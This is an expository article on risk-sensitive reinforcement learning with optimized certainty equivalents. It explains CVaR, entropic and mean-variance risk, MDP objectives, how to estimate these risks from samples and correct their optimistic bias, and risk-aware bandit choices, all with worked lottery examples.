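# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with optimized certainty equivalents, and why their risk is hard to estimate from samples

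## What an optimized certainty equivalent is and what the agent must learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Rewards are numbers, such as the profit of a trading program or the health score of a patient whose treatment a program selects. Chance affects what follows an action, so the same behaviour can bring a large reward one day and a small one the next. The standard theory ranks behaviours by their average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a number that gives bad outcomes more weight. The optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) is a formula that yields a family of such numbers. The outcomes that affect it most are often rare, and an agent with limited observations may see few of them or none.

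### Why the average may not be enough

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) compares two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, while the other pays 50 for certain. Both average 50, yet most people take the sure 50. An agent that maximises the average is indifferent between the two, and would give up the sure 50 for a 5% chance of 1,001. Maximising the average suits someone who plays many times for small stakes, but is much less suitable for medical treatment or transport, two of the fields where Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, consider the average inadequate.

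Economists have long addressed this problem with the certainty equivalent. It requires a utility function, which converts money into satisfaction and flattens as the amount grows. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's average utility. With the square root as the utility function, the first lottery has an average utility of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. A sure 2.5 has the same utility, so the lottery's certainty equivalent is 2.5.

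This works well for a single choice but is awkward for a series of them. Adding 100 to both outcomes of the lottery raises its certainty equivalent from 2.5 to about 124.5, which is about 22 more than the amount added. So an agent that collects rewards step by step would have to keep track of how much it already held in order to value the next gamble.

### The formula and the split η

The OCE keeps the utility function u but treats sure amounts separately. For an uncertain reward X,

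OCE(X) = the largest value over η of η + E[u(X − η)],

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain η as consumption. Someone with an uncertain future income X takes the amount η now, at face value, and leaves X − η for later. If the income turns out smaller than η, the remainder is a debt, and u counts debts at face value or more. It counts a surplus at face value or less. Taking too little therefore wastes part of the income and taking too much risks an expensive debt. The best split η balances the two, and it depends on the probabilities, which a learner does not know.

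Suppose a lottery pays 1 with probability 0.98 and 0 with probability 0.02, and the utility function multiplies every debt by 20 and ignores every surplus. An agent that sets η = 0.5 receives 0.5 for certain. With probability 0.98 it also has a surplus, which adds nothing, and with probability 0.02 it owes 0.5, which counts as −10. The total is 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.3. At η = 1 the total is 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. At η = 1.1 the agent is in debt even when the lottery pays 1, and the total drops to −1.3. The best choice is η = 1, so the OCE is 0.6.

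The utility function u must be non-decreasing and concave (its slope never rises), with u(0) = 0 and a slope of 1 at 0. If u has a kink at 0, its slope must be at least 1 just to the left and at most 1 just to the right. In the example, the slope drops from 20 to 0.

Most of the OCE's useful properties follow easily from these conditions. A concave curve lies on or below its tangent, so u(t) is never larger than t. Hence η + E[u(X − η)] is never larger than η + E[X − η], which equals E[X], and the OCE never exceeds the mean. The OCE also never falls below the worst outcome, because if η is set to that outcome, X − η is never negative and neither is u(X − η). For a sure amount, the mean and the worst outcome both equal that amount, so the OCE does too.

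Adding a constant to every outcome shifts the OCE by that constant, because raising η by the same amount leaves the remainder unchanged. The square-root certainty equivalent lacked this property. The OCE is also monotone, meaning that if one reward is at least as large as another in every outcome, its OCE is at least as large too. Finally, the OCE is concave, so diversifying by taking half of each of two uncertain payoffs is worth at least the average of their separate values.

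Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle devised the OCE formula outside machine learning, for optimisation under uncertain constraints. Their *Expected Utility, Penalty Functions, and Duality in Stochastic Nonlinear Programming* (1986) replaced the uncertain part of the problem with a certainty equivalent. Their *An Old-New Concept of Convex Risk Measures* (2007) showed that the OCE with its sign reversed is a convex risk measure and includes several measures already in use as special cases. Finance theorists had defined the class of convex risk measures by axioms between the two papers.

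### Five risk measures and one lottery

Each choice of u gives a different risk measure. The table shows five of them for the lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.98 and 0 otherwise.

| Risk measure | Utility u(t) | Best η | Value of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | any | 0.98 |
| Mean minus half the variance | t − t²/2 up to t = 1, then constant at 1/2 | 0.98 | 0.970 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.05 | t/τ below 0, then 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
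| Entropic risk at β = 10 | (1 − exp(−βt))/β | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Worst-case value | −∞ below 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utility u(t) = t leaves debts and surpluses unchanged, so η cancels out and the OCE is the mean. An agent with this utility is risk-neutral.

The quadratic utility gives the mean-variance criterion, E[X] − c·Var(X), where c is the weight on variance. The lottery's variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, so with c = 1/2 its value is 0.98 − 0.0098, or about 0.970. A utility function must not decrease, but a plain quadratic does once t passes 1/(2c), so Xu and colleagues use a version that stays flat from that point on. As a result, the OCE equals the mean-variance criterion only when no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c).

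Rewards between 0 and 1 always meet this condition when c = 1/2. The lottery with a prize of 1,000 does not, because the prize exceeds the mean by 950. The lottery's mean minus half its variance is 50 − 23,750 = −23,700, which would rank it far below receiving nothing, even though it can never lose money. The OCE with the flattened utility is about 0.026, which is very cautious but still lies between the worst outcome and the mean, as every OCE must.

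Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average reward over the worst τ fraction of outcomes. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, credit it to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev (2000). Its utility function is the one from the worked example, with debts multiplied by 1/τ. In the lottery, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% that give a reward of 0 and another 3% that give 1, so CVaR at τ = 0.05 is 3/5 = 0.6. For any τ of at least 0.02, CVaR is 1 − 0.02/τ, which falls from 0.98 at τ = 1 to 0 at τ = 0.02.

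Xu and colleagues list CVaR as the average reward given that the reward is at or below its τ-quantile, the smallest value that the reward stays at or below with probability at least τ. This common shortcut is correct for continuous distributions but wrong for the lottery. The lottery's 0.05-quantile is 1 and no outcome exceeds 1, so the shortcut averages over every outcome and returns the plain mean of 0.98. The OCE formula gives the right answer because it can count part of the probability of a single outcome.

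Entropic risk uses an exponential utility, under which the penalty for a debt grows ever faster with its size. The maximisation over η has a closed solution,

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)],

and the best η equals this value. For this utility the OCE and the older certainty equivalent agree. At β = 10 the average of exp(−βX) is 0.98 × exp(−10) + 0.02, or about 0.02004, and the result is about 0.391. Nearly all of that average comes from the outcome with probability 0.02.

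For small β, entropic risk is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. At β = 1, the entropic risk is 0.966 and the approximation is 0.970. At β = 10, the approximation gives 0.882, more than twice the true value, because the variance doesn't reflect how much weight the exponential puts on the zero outcome. Entropic risk also doesn't scale in proportion to the rewards. If the prize doubles from 1 to 2, the CVaR doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, but the entropic risk at β = 10 rises only from 0.3910 to 0.3912.

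The sign of β differs between papers. Mortensen and Talebi use a positive β for risk aversion, while Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues write the formula with the opposite sign and use a negative β.

The last utility function allows no debt. Any η above the smallest possible reward makes the expression minus infinity, so the best η is that smallest reward, and the OCE equals it. The OCE is 0 for this lottery and would still be 0 if the bad outcome had a probability of one in a billion. Entropic risk approaches this worst-case value as β grows, and CVaR approaches it as τ shrinks.

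Ben-Tal and Teboulle used duality theory to show that the same values can be calculated with altered probabilities. An imagined opponent changes the probabilities of the outcomes to lower the average reward, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The OCE is the lowest sum of altered average and penalty that the opponent can reach. For CVaR, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to 1/τ without penalty, but no more. At τ = 0.05, this raises the chance of a zero from 0.02 to 0.4, and the average becomes 0.6. For entropic risk, the penalty is 1/β times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. At β = 10, the opponent does best by raising the chance of a zero from 0.02 to about 0.998. A small error in estimating the original 0.02 from samples can therefore cause a large error in the value.

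### Decisions over many steps

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model for an agent that acts repeatedly. It has S states and A actions, and the current state and action alone determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In a warehouse, for example, the state could be the number of items in stock and the action the number to order, with customer demand being random. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Many policies depend only on the current state, but a policy can also use earlier states and rewards.

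The return is the agent's total reward. In some problems, the agent collects it over an episode of H steps. In others, the process never ends, and a discount factor γ below 1 gives each reward less weight than the one before. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this number serves as the effective horizon and is also written H. For example, H is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

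For a risk-neutral agent, the best attainable value V(s) from a state s satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = the largest value over actions a of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ the random next state. The equation reduces a long plan to a series of one-step choices. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side again and again. Each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so the guesses converge to the true values. This procedure is value iteration.

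The study of risk in MDPs started with entropic risk. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) adapted value iteration to maximise the certainty equivalent of finite processes, and gave a second procedure for infinite ones. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, it was the first work in the field, and it gave the field its name.

An OCE can enter an MDP in two places. The recursive OCE, which some authors call dynamic or iterated, replaces the average in the Bellman equation:

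V(s) = the largest value over actions a of r(s, a) + γ OCE(V(s′)).

Here the agent applies the risk measure afresh at every step, to the value of the state that comes next. The static OCE applies it once, to the total reward of the episode, and the agent looks for the policy that achieves

the largest value over policies and η of η + E[u(r₁ + … + r_H − η)].

The recursive and static values can differ considerably, for example when an agent plays the 0.98/0.02 lottery ten times in a row and adds up the prizes. The average total is 9.8. Under the recursive CVaR at τ = 0.05, each round is worth 0.6, and the shift property lets the rounds add up to 6 for the whole episode. The static CVaR is the average total over the worst 5% of episodes. In those episodes the agent misses about 1.34 prizes on average, which gives a value of about 8.66. The recursive value is lower because it treats every round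 as though it fell among that round's own worst 5%, and ten such rounds in one episode are extremely unlikely. Entropic risk is an exception. Xu and colleagues note that its recursive and static versions are equivalent in undiscounted episodes. At β = 10, both give a value of about 3.91 for the ten rounds.

The right objective depends on the application. Mortensen and Talebi observe that a static objective may let the agent pass through very risky states as long as the risk of the whole trajectory stays under control, which is unacceptable in some safety-critical applications, and that a recursive objective can be too conservative. Wang and colleagues find the static version easier to interpret and leave the choice to the user. The two objectives also need different algorithms, because the recursive one has a Bellman equation, while the best policy for the static one may depend on the rewards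 the agent has already collected.

### Where the data come from and what counts as success

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. A learning agent has to infer them from observed transitions, and how hard that is depends on who chooses the transitions it sees.

A simulator, or generative model, gives the learner the most access. It returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities for any state and action the learner chooses, so the only question is how many draws the learner needs. In online learning, the agent acts over a series of episodes and sees only the states its own actions lead to. It must reach a distant state to learn about it, and it collects poor rewards while it explores. In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset that an earlier policy generated, such as old hospital records, and cannot add to it. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive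 Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies both the recursive and the static OCE in this setting, where success depends on how well the earlier policy covered the situations the best policy would meet.

Sample complexity measures how hard the problem is when the learner has a simulator. It is the number of samples needed to ensure an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee must hold for every MDP of the given size, since the learner doesn't know in advance which one it faces. The δ allows for unrepresentative samples.

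The error can refer to either of two tasks. In value learning, the agent must estimate the optimal values to within ε. In policy learning, it must find a policy whose true value is within ε of the best. Mortensen and Talebi prove, for any OCE applied recursively, that if the estimated values are within ε of the optimal ones, then the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value falls short of the optimal value by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε at γ = 0.9.

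The usual measure for online learning is regret, the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes. An agent that falls short by 0.5 in each of its first 100 episodes and follows an optimal policy afterwards has a regret of 50, however long it continues. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

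### The cost for a risk-neutral agent

The natural yardstick for the price of risk sensitivity is the number of samples that a risk-neutral agent needs with a simulator. Up to constants and logarithmic factors it is

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³).

Mortensen and Talebi credit this result to Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen, who proved in 2013 that a simple method achieves it for both tasks when ε is small enough. The method draws the same number of samples for every state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting MDP. The three also proved that no method for value learning can do substantially better. Gen Li and colleagues later extended the guarantee to the full range of ε with slightly modified methods.

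For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the formula gives 500,000 samples, or 1,000 per state-action pair. Halving ε quadruples the number. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with the same ε multiplies it by a thousand, although ε is then only a hundredth of the largest possible return.

The factor SA appears because each state–action pair has its own unknown probabilities, and the factor 1/ε² appears because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Values range up to the horizon H, so an average of N sampled values is off by roughly H/√N. This error enters at each of about H steps, so the total error is roughly H²/√N, and getting it below ε takes about H⁴/ε² samples per pair. The optimal bound has H³ because the random fluctuations at separate steps partly cancel when the agent adds up its rewards. This saving relies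 on the objective being the average of a plain sum. Most risk measures lack this structure, and Mortensen and Talebi warn that the techniques behind the risk-neutral bound do not carry over to them.

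## Estimating the risk of one payoff from samples

In the simplest version of the learning problem, the learner must estimate OCE(X) for one uncertain reward X from n independent draws, X₁ to X_n, with no states or actions involved. An agent in an MDP faces this problem for every state and action, because it has to value the random next state that follows.

### The plug-in estimate

The obvious method treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. The result is the plug-in estimate,

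the largest value over η of η + (1/n) Σ u(Xᵢ − η).

For u(t) = t, the plug-in estimate is the sample mean, which is correct on average. For other utilities, it tends to be too high. At η*, the best split for the true distribution, the expression's average over repeated samples is exactly OCE(X). The plug-in estimate is the expression's largest value over all η, so it is at least as large as the value at η* in every sample, and its average is at least OCE(X).

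This happens because the learner chooses η and evaluates it on the same data. For entropic risk, Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024) reach the same conclusion from the concavity of the logarithm in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, and their inequality is strict unless the payoff is constant. Like most papers on this problem, theirs measures losses instead of rewards. This only flips the signs, so a value that is too high for a reward corresponds to a risk that is too low for a loss.

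### Fifty draws from the lottery

The 0.98/0.02 lottery shows how large the errors can be. The table lists what a learner with 50 draws would estimate.

| Zeros among 50 draws | Probability | Sample mean | CVaR at τ = 0.05 | Entropic risk at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 3 or more | 0.078 | 0.94 or less | 0 | 0.281 or less |
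| Average estimate | | 0.98 | 0.624 | 0.591 |
| True value | | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.391 |

The sample contains no zero with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 0.364, and then looks exactly like a sample from a sure prize of 1. In that case the sample mean is off by only 0.02, but the CVaR estimate is off by 0.4, at 1.0 instead of 0.6. An agent using this estimate to choose between the lottery and a sure 0.9 would pick the lottery.

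The ratio of the two errors is 20, which is 1/τ. If a fraction p of the draws are zeros, and p is at most τ, the sample mean is 1 − p and the CVaR estimate is 1 − p/τ, so an error in p changes the CVaR estimate 1/τ times as much as it changes the mean. Estimating the mean with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.02 takes 49 draws of this lottery, while estimating CVaR equally well takes 19,600, or 400 times as many. That factor is for this one payoff; the growth in 1/τ over all payoffs is slower.

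Entropic risk does worse when the zeros are missing. Its estimate is then too high by 0.609, about 30 times the error of the mean, while one zero too many lowers it by only 0.069. As a result, the estimate is too high by 0.20 on average, half the true value. The CVaR errors nearly cancel, leaving the average estimate too high by only 0.024. All of that excess comes from samples with three or more zeros, where the estimate stops at 0 instead of falling further.

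### Two sources of error

Write Ĝ(η) for the expression inside the plug-in estimate, and η̂ for the split that maximises it. The total error then has two parts:

plug-in estimate − OCE(X) = [Ĝ(η̂) − Ĝ(η*)] + [Ĝ(η*) − OCE(X)].

The second bracket is the error of an ordinary average, since Ĝ(η*) is η* plus the sample average of u(X − η*). It has mean zero and a typical size of order 1/√n. The first bracket is how much fitting η to the sample raises the estimate. It is never negative, and it accounts for the whole bias.

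When u is smooth, the first bracket is only of order 1/n, because Ĝ is flat at its maximum. Moving from η̂ to η* therefore changes Ĝ in proportion to (η̂ − η*)², and η̂ − η* is of order 1/√n.

For the mean-variance criterion, for example, u(t) = t − t²/2, the best split is the mean, and the first bracket is half the squared error of the sample mean. With 50 draws from the lottery, the first bracket averages 0.0002. The second has a typical size of 0.029, about 150 times as much.

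The argument fails at the kink in CVaR's utility. In a sample with three zeros, the best split jumps from 1 to 0, which raises the estimate from −0.2 to 0. Entropic risk has a smooth utility, but at β = 10 it is so steep that 50 draws are far too few to make the second-order term negligible.

### Error bounds for smooth, curved utilities

Ghosh, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2024), in *Concentration Bounds for Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Estimation*, use this decomposition to bound the estimation error. They assume that the slope of u changes at a rate of at most L (smoothness) and at least μ (strong curvature). The upper limit ensures that an error in η affects the risk estimate only to second order. The lower limit ensures that η̂ is close to η*, because without curvature Ĝ could be nearly flat over a wide range, making many splits nearly optimal.

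Under these conditions and some limits on the moments of X, the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate is at most

(2/n) Var(u(X − η*)) + terms of order 1/n² and 1/n³,

where the smaller terms contain the factor L²/μ⁴. The rate of 1/n is the same as for an ordinary average. For the mean-variance criterion, the lottery and 50 draws, the bound allows a typical error of 0.042, and the true figure is 0.029, so little is lost.

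Their second result limits the probability of a large error when X is sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The probability that the estimate is off by more than ε then falls roughly like exp(−c·n·ε²) for small ε, as it does for a sample mean, but only like exp(−c·n·ε) for large ε. Ghosh and colleagues explain that this slower, sub-exponential rate is unavoidable because a strongly curved utility penalises a shortfall at least in proportion to its square, and the square of a normal variable has heavier tails than the variable itself. The probability of a large error in η still falls at the faster Gaussian rate.

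The constants in this bound depend on η*, which the learner doesn't know, so it can't compute a confidence interval from the bound. According to the paper, this rules out the usual regret-minimising algorithms built on such intervals.

The two curvature conditions also exclude much of the OCE family. CVaR's utility fails both because it has a kink at 0 and is linear elsewhere. The utility behind the worst-case value isn't finite. For unbounded payoffs, the exponential utility of entropic risk also fails both, since its curvature has neither an upper limit nor a positive lower one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, only the curvature between −1 and 1 matters, and entropic risk satisfies both conditions. But at β = 10 the ratio L/μ is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes the bound useless in practice.

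When the range is unbounded, the theorem's strong curvature requirement also excludes the flattened quadratic utility that makes mean-variance a true OCE. The theorem therefore covers mean-variance only with the plain quadratic utility.

### Error bounds for utilities with a limited slope

An earlier result, from *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (Prashanth and Bhat, 2019), covers CVaR. It assumes only that u is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some number L. The paper compares the sample with the true distribution using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement (probability times distance) that turns one distribution into the other. If a sample of the lottery contains no zeros, a probability of 0.02 must move by a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.02.

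For a fixed η, shifting a little probability by some distance changes the average of u(X − η) by at most L times that movement. This holds for every η, so it holds for the maximum too:

|plug-in estimate − OCE(X)| ≤ L × Wasserstein distance.

CVaR has L = 1/τ. In the lottery, the bound is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which equals the error in the table, so the inequality cannot be improved in general.

The error rates follow from known results on how fast the distribution of a sample approaches the true one. The expected error shrinks like 1/√n if X has a finite moment of some order above 2. Heavier tails slow this down. With finite moments only up to order 1.5, Prashanth and Bhat obtain a rate of n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many draws. For sub-Gaussian payoffs, the probability of an error above ε falls like exp(−c·n·ε²/L²). Smooth, strongly curved utilities cannot have this Gaussian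 rate, but it holds here because a utility with limited slope doesn't square the shortfalls.

The version of this bound with explicit constants is very loose. For the lottery's CVaR, even after a shift that makes the prize 0, it gives no information about an error of 0.1 until the sample exceeds a billion draws, although the typical error falls to 0.1 after 784. The method can treat many risk measures with one proof, but Ghosh and colleagues also criticise its constants as conservative. They also note that a limit on the slope excludes the mean-variance criterion, so neither set of assumptions contains the other.

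### Updating the estimate with each draw

The plug-in estimate requires a new maximisation whenever a draw arrives. Ghosh and colleagues analyse a cheaper method for data that come one at a time, known as stochastic approximation. It relies on a property of the best split: raising η by a small amount gains that amount now and costs u′(X − η) times as much later, so at the optimum the average of u′(X − η) is 1. After draw X_j the learner updates

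η_j = η_{j−1} + γ_j (1 − u′(X_j − η_{j−1})),

where the step size γ_j shrinks as b/j^α, with α between 0.5 and 1. For the mean-variance criterion the bracket is simply X_j − η_{j−1}, so the split moves a fraction of the way towards each new draw. For CVaR at τ = 0.05, the split would rise by γ_j after a draw above it and fall by 19γ_j after a draw below it. The two movements balance when 5% of the draws fall below the split. CVaR is outside the theorem's assumptions, but the rule is the same.

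The learner averages all the splits so far and puts the average into the OCE formula. After m draws, the mean squared error of the averaged split is of order 1/m and the expected error of the OCE estimate is of order 1/√m, the same rates as for the plug-in estimate. For the averaged split, these rates also require that the curvature of u doesn't change abruptly. The saving applies only to the search for η, because the last step still averages u over all past draws at the final split. The learner must therefore keep the data, unless u is quadratic, in which case running totals of X and X² are enough.

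Both experiments in the paper apply the mean-variance criterion to losses and are repeated 1,000 times. The first draws losses from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 25, so the true risk is 0.5 + 12.5 = 13. The errors of both estimators shrink quickly. By direct calculation, the plug-in estimate has a typical error of 0.26 after 5,000 draws, or 2% of the true risk.

The second experiment models a portfolio of 25 loans, each with a 5% chance of default and a loss of between 1 and 2. The paper gives the true risk as 3.285, which would be correct if defaults were independent. But the model links them slightly through shared factors, which raises the true risk to about 3.37. Neither experiment involves a steep utility or a payoff whose value depends on a single rare outcome, so they don't test the conditions under which the estimates for the lottery failed.

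### Unbounded payoffs and shortfall risk

*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (Gupte, Prashanth and Bhat, 2026) drops the requirement of strong curvature and allows unbounded payoffs. It requires the average of u(X − η) to be finite for every η, which restricts the payoff and the utility together. With an exponential utility, for instance, the tails of the losses must fall exponentially fast.

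They start from the same optimality condition, that u′(X − η) averages 1 at the best split. In finance, the utility-based shortfall risk of a position is the smallest amount of money that brings the expected penalty on the remaining loss down to a chosen limit. With u′ as the penalty and 1 as the limit, that amount is the best split, so an OCE is a shortfall risk plus one further average.

The learner can find the split by bisection, because the sample average of u′(X − η) never falls as η rises. It tries the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the solution, and repeats. For the lottery's entropic risk at β = 10 with known probabilities, the average is 2.97 at η = 0.5, which is above 1, so the split must be lower. The average is 0.24 at η = 0.25 and 0.85 at η = 0.375, both below 1, so the split must be above 0.375. Twenty steps locate the answer, 0.391, to within a millionth.

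Gupte and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the resulting estimate by

108 (σ₁² + 1) T² / √m,

where m is the number of draws, T limits the size of the payoff's moments and σ₁² limits the variance of u′(X − η*). This variance is a useful measure of difficulty. For the lottery it is about 0.02 under the mean-variance criterion and about 49 under entropic risk at β = 10.

The bound covers many utilities that the earlier results exclude, but its rate is weaker. If the squared error shrinks like 1/√m, halving the typical error takes 16 times as many draws, compared with four times as many if it shrinks like 1/m. The slow rate is probably an artifact of the proof, because the same paper shows that for Lipschitz utilities the expected absolute error shrinks like 1/√m, which would normally go with a squared error of order 1/m.

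### Gradients for improving a decision

Often the payoff depends on a decision θ, such as the weights of a portfolio, and the aim is to find the θ with the best OCE. A gradient method improves θ in small steps and needs to know how the OCE responds to each change. Gupte and colleagues show that, for a payoff F(θ),

gradient of the OCE = E[u′(F(θ) − η*) × gradient of F(θ)].

The best split also changes with θ, but this has no first-order effect, again because the objective is flat at its maximum. The factors u′, which average 1, weight the outcomes in the same way that the imagined opponent changes their probabilities. In the lottery at β = 10, nearly all the weight falls on the zero, so a gradient estimate from a sample without zeros misses nearly all of that weight.

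To estimate the gradient, the learner finds η̂ by bisection and averages the weighted gradients over the same m draws. The mean squared error is of order 1/m, provided that the gradients of F are bounded and u′ has finite variance. The estimate has a bias because η̂ comes from the same sample, so the algorithm uses k draws at step k to make the bias fade. After n steps, the authors prove the following:

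- If the objective is strongly curved around a single best θ, the expected squared distance to it is of order 1/n.
- If the objective is convex in terms of losses but not strongly curved, the average of the θ values has an expected shortfall of order 1/√n.
- If the objective has no such shape, the smallest squared gradient along the way is of order 1/√n, which shows only that the method approaches a point where small changes stop helping.

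These rates are in terms of the number of steps. Step k uses k draws, so 1,000 steps use about 500,000 draws. In terms of the total number of draws N, the shortfall in the second case shrinks only like N^(−1/4).

The gradient formula requires a twice differentiable utility, so it doesn't cover CVaR, but the paper tests CVaR anyway. On stock-market data, its algorithm found a portfolio with the same CVaR as a standard solver's, 0.0239, and an annual return of 12.6% against 12.5%. The paper also proposes smooth substitutes for CVaR. One of them, α ln(1 + exp(x/α)) for a loss x, has a slope below 1 everywhere, so setting money aside never lowers the computed risk, and the formula as printed reduces to the average loss. Consistent with this, the substitute's portfolio had a much higher return, 21.4%, and a worse CVaR, 0.0348.

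### Correcting the optimistic bias

More data eventually removes the bias, but entropic risk can require a very large sample. Sadana and colleagues give the example of an insurer whose losses follow a gamma distribution with mean 2.4. The lowest premium the insurer should accept is the entropic risk of the loss, which is 3.27 at a risk aversion of 2. Estimating this risk from samples requires averaging exp(2 × loss), whose standard deviation is about 14,000 times its mean. In simulations with 50 to 500 observed losses, the more risk-averse insurers set their premiums clearly too low even with 500.

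One remedy is the leave-one-out estimate, which evaluates each draw at a split chosen on the other n − 1 draws. Such a split can't beat the best one, so for a reward the estimate is too low on average. For the lottery's CVaR with 50 draws, it averages 0.555, compared with 0.624 for the plug-in estimate and a true value of 0.6. The estimate is very unstable for entropic risk. If the sample contains a single zero, the split chosen on the other 49 draws is η = 1. The zero then leaves a debt of 1, whose exponential utility is about −2,200. This brings the estimate down to −43.6, even though the lottery never pays less than 0.

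Another remedy subtracts an estimate of the bias. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Wang, 2025) describes a general correction of this kind for decisions that a learner optimises and evaluates on the same data. The correction extends Akaike's criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. For entropic risk, it is the sample variance of exp(−βX) divided by nβ times the square of its sample mean. In the lottery, this removes only 0.05 of the average bias of 0.20, because the sample variance is zero when the sample contains no zeros, which is when the estimate is worst.

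Sadana and colleagues propose using simulation to correct the plug-in estimate. The learner fits a distribution to the data, draws many samples of the original size from it, and computes the plug-in estimate for each. Because the exact entropic risk of the fitted distribution is known, the learner can calculate the error of each estimate. It then corrects the original estimate by the median error. The correction tends to zero as the sample grows, so the corrected estimate still converges to the true value.

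The choice of the fitted distribution decides whether this works. The ordinary bootstrap resamples the data themselves and cannot produce an outcome that the data lack. A mixture of normal distributions can, but the standard fit by maximum likelihood still gives too small a correction, because it concentrates on typical outcomes. The authors therefore offer two other fits:

- The first splits the data into bins, computes the entropic risk of each bin, and adjusts the mixture until artificial bins show the same spread of values.
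- The second looks only at the worst outcome in each bin and finds a normal distribution whose worst outcomes match. It gives this distribution half the weight and puts the other half on a single point that preserves the mean.

The experiment tested the estimators on three projects whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random amount, with 10,000 draws, 1,000 repetitions and a risk aversion of 3. The existing methods clearly underestimated the risk of the two larger projects. The leave-one-out estimate overstated risk on average, yet was too low in more than 75% of the repetitions. The first new fit removed much of the bias, while the second overstated the risk. The error was large enough to reverse the ranking. The largest project came out best under most existing methods, but the smallest came out best under the corrected estimates.

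All these corrections extrapolate from the bad outcomes in the sample to worse ones. If all fifty draws are 1, the sample has no bad outcomes to extrapolate from, and an estimator that returned 0.6 for it would be wrong for a payoff that is always 1.

The same paper also simulates an insurer and five households. The corrected estimates led to safer contracts and higher premiums than standard cross-validation did. Premiums also rose with the sample size, which the paper attributes to more accurate estimates of risk. But with the gamma distribution used in the simulation, the entropic risk of a household's full loss is infinite for any risk aversion above 2.2, and four of the five households have values from 2.3 to 2.9. The estimates for those four keep growing with more data because they have no finite value to approach.

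## Choosing between options with unknown risk: bandits

A multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which an agent uses estimates of risk to make decisions. The agent has K options, called arms, and each arm gives a random reward from its own unknown distribution. In every round the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. This is an MDP with a single state, so an action affects only the immediate reward and what the agent learns. A clinical trial fits the model if each patient receives one of K treatments.

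The agent's goal may be best-arm identification, where only its final choice of arm after testing counts, or regret minimisation, where every round counts. For average rewards, *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) expresses regret as the sum of each arm's gap (its shortfall from the best arm) times the expected number of rounds spent on it. A risk-sensitive agent can measure the gaps in OCE values instead.

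### From an estimation error to a wrong choice

Suppose a safe arm always pays 0.85 and a risky arm is the 0.98/0.02 lottery. The agent ranks arms by CVaR at τ = 0.05, which is 0.85 for the safe arm and 0.6 for the risky arm, so the safe arm is better. The agent knows what the safe arm pays but has to estimate the risky arm's CVaR. It draws the risky arm n times, computes the plug-in estimate, and commits to whichever arm looks better.

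Each percentage point of zeros lowers the estimate by 0.2, so the risky arm has the higher estimate whenever fewer than 0.75% of the draws are zeros. With 50 draws this requires no zeros, and with 200 draws it requires at most one.

| Test draws of the risky arm | Chance of choosing it | Expected regret over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 920 |
| 133 | 0.07 | 200 |
| 134 | 0.25 | 650 |
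| 200 | 0.09 | 270 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 250 |

An extra draw can make a mistake more likely. A single zero is enough to reject the risky arm after 133 draws but not after 134, so the chance of a mistake more than triples. The task is much easier for a risk-neutral agent, which should prefer the risky arm. After 50 draws, it chooses wrongly only if at least eight are zeros, which has a probability of less than 1 in 100,000.

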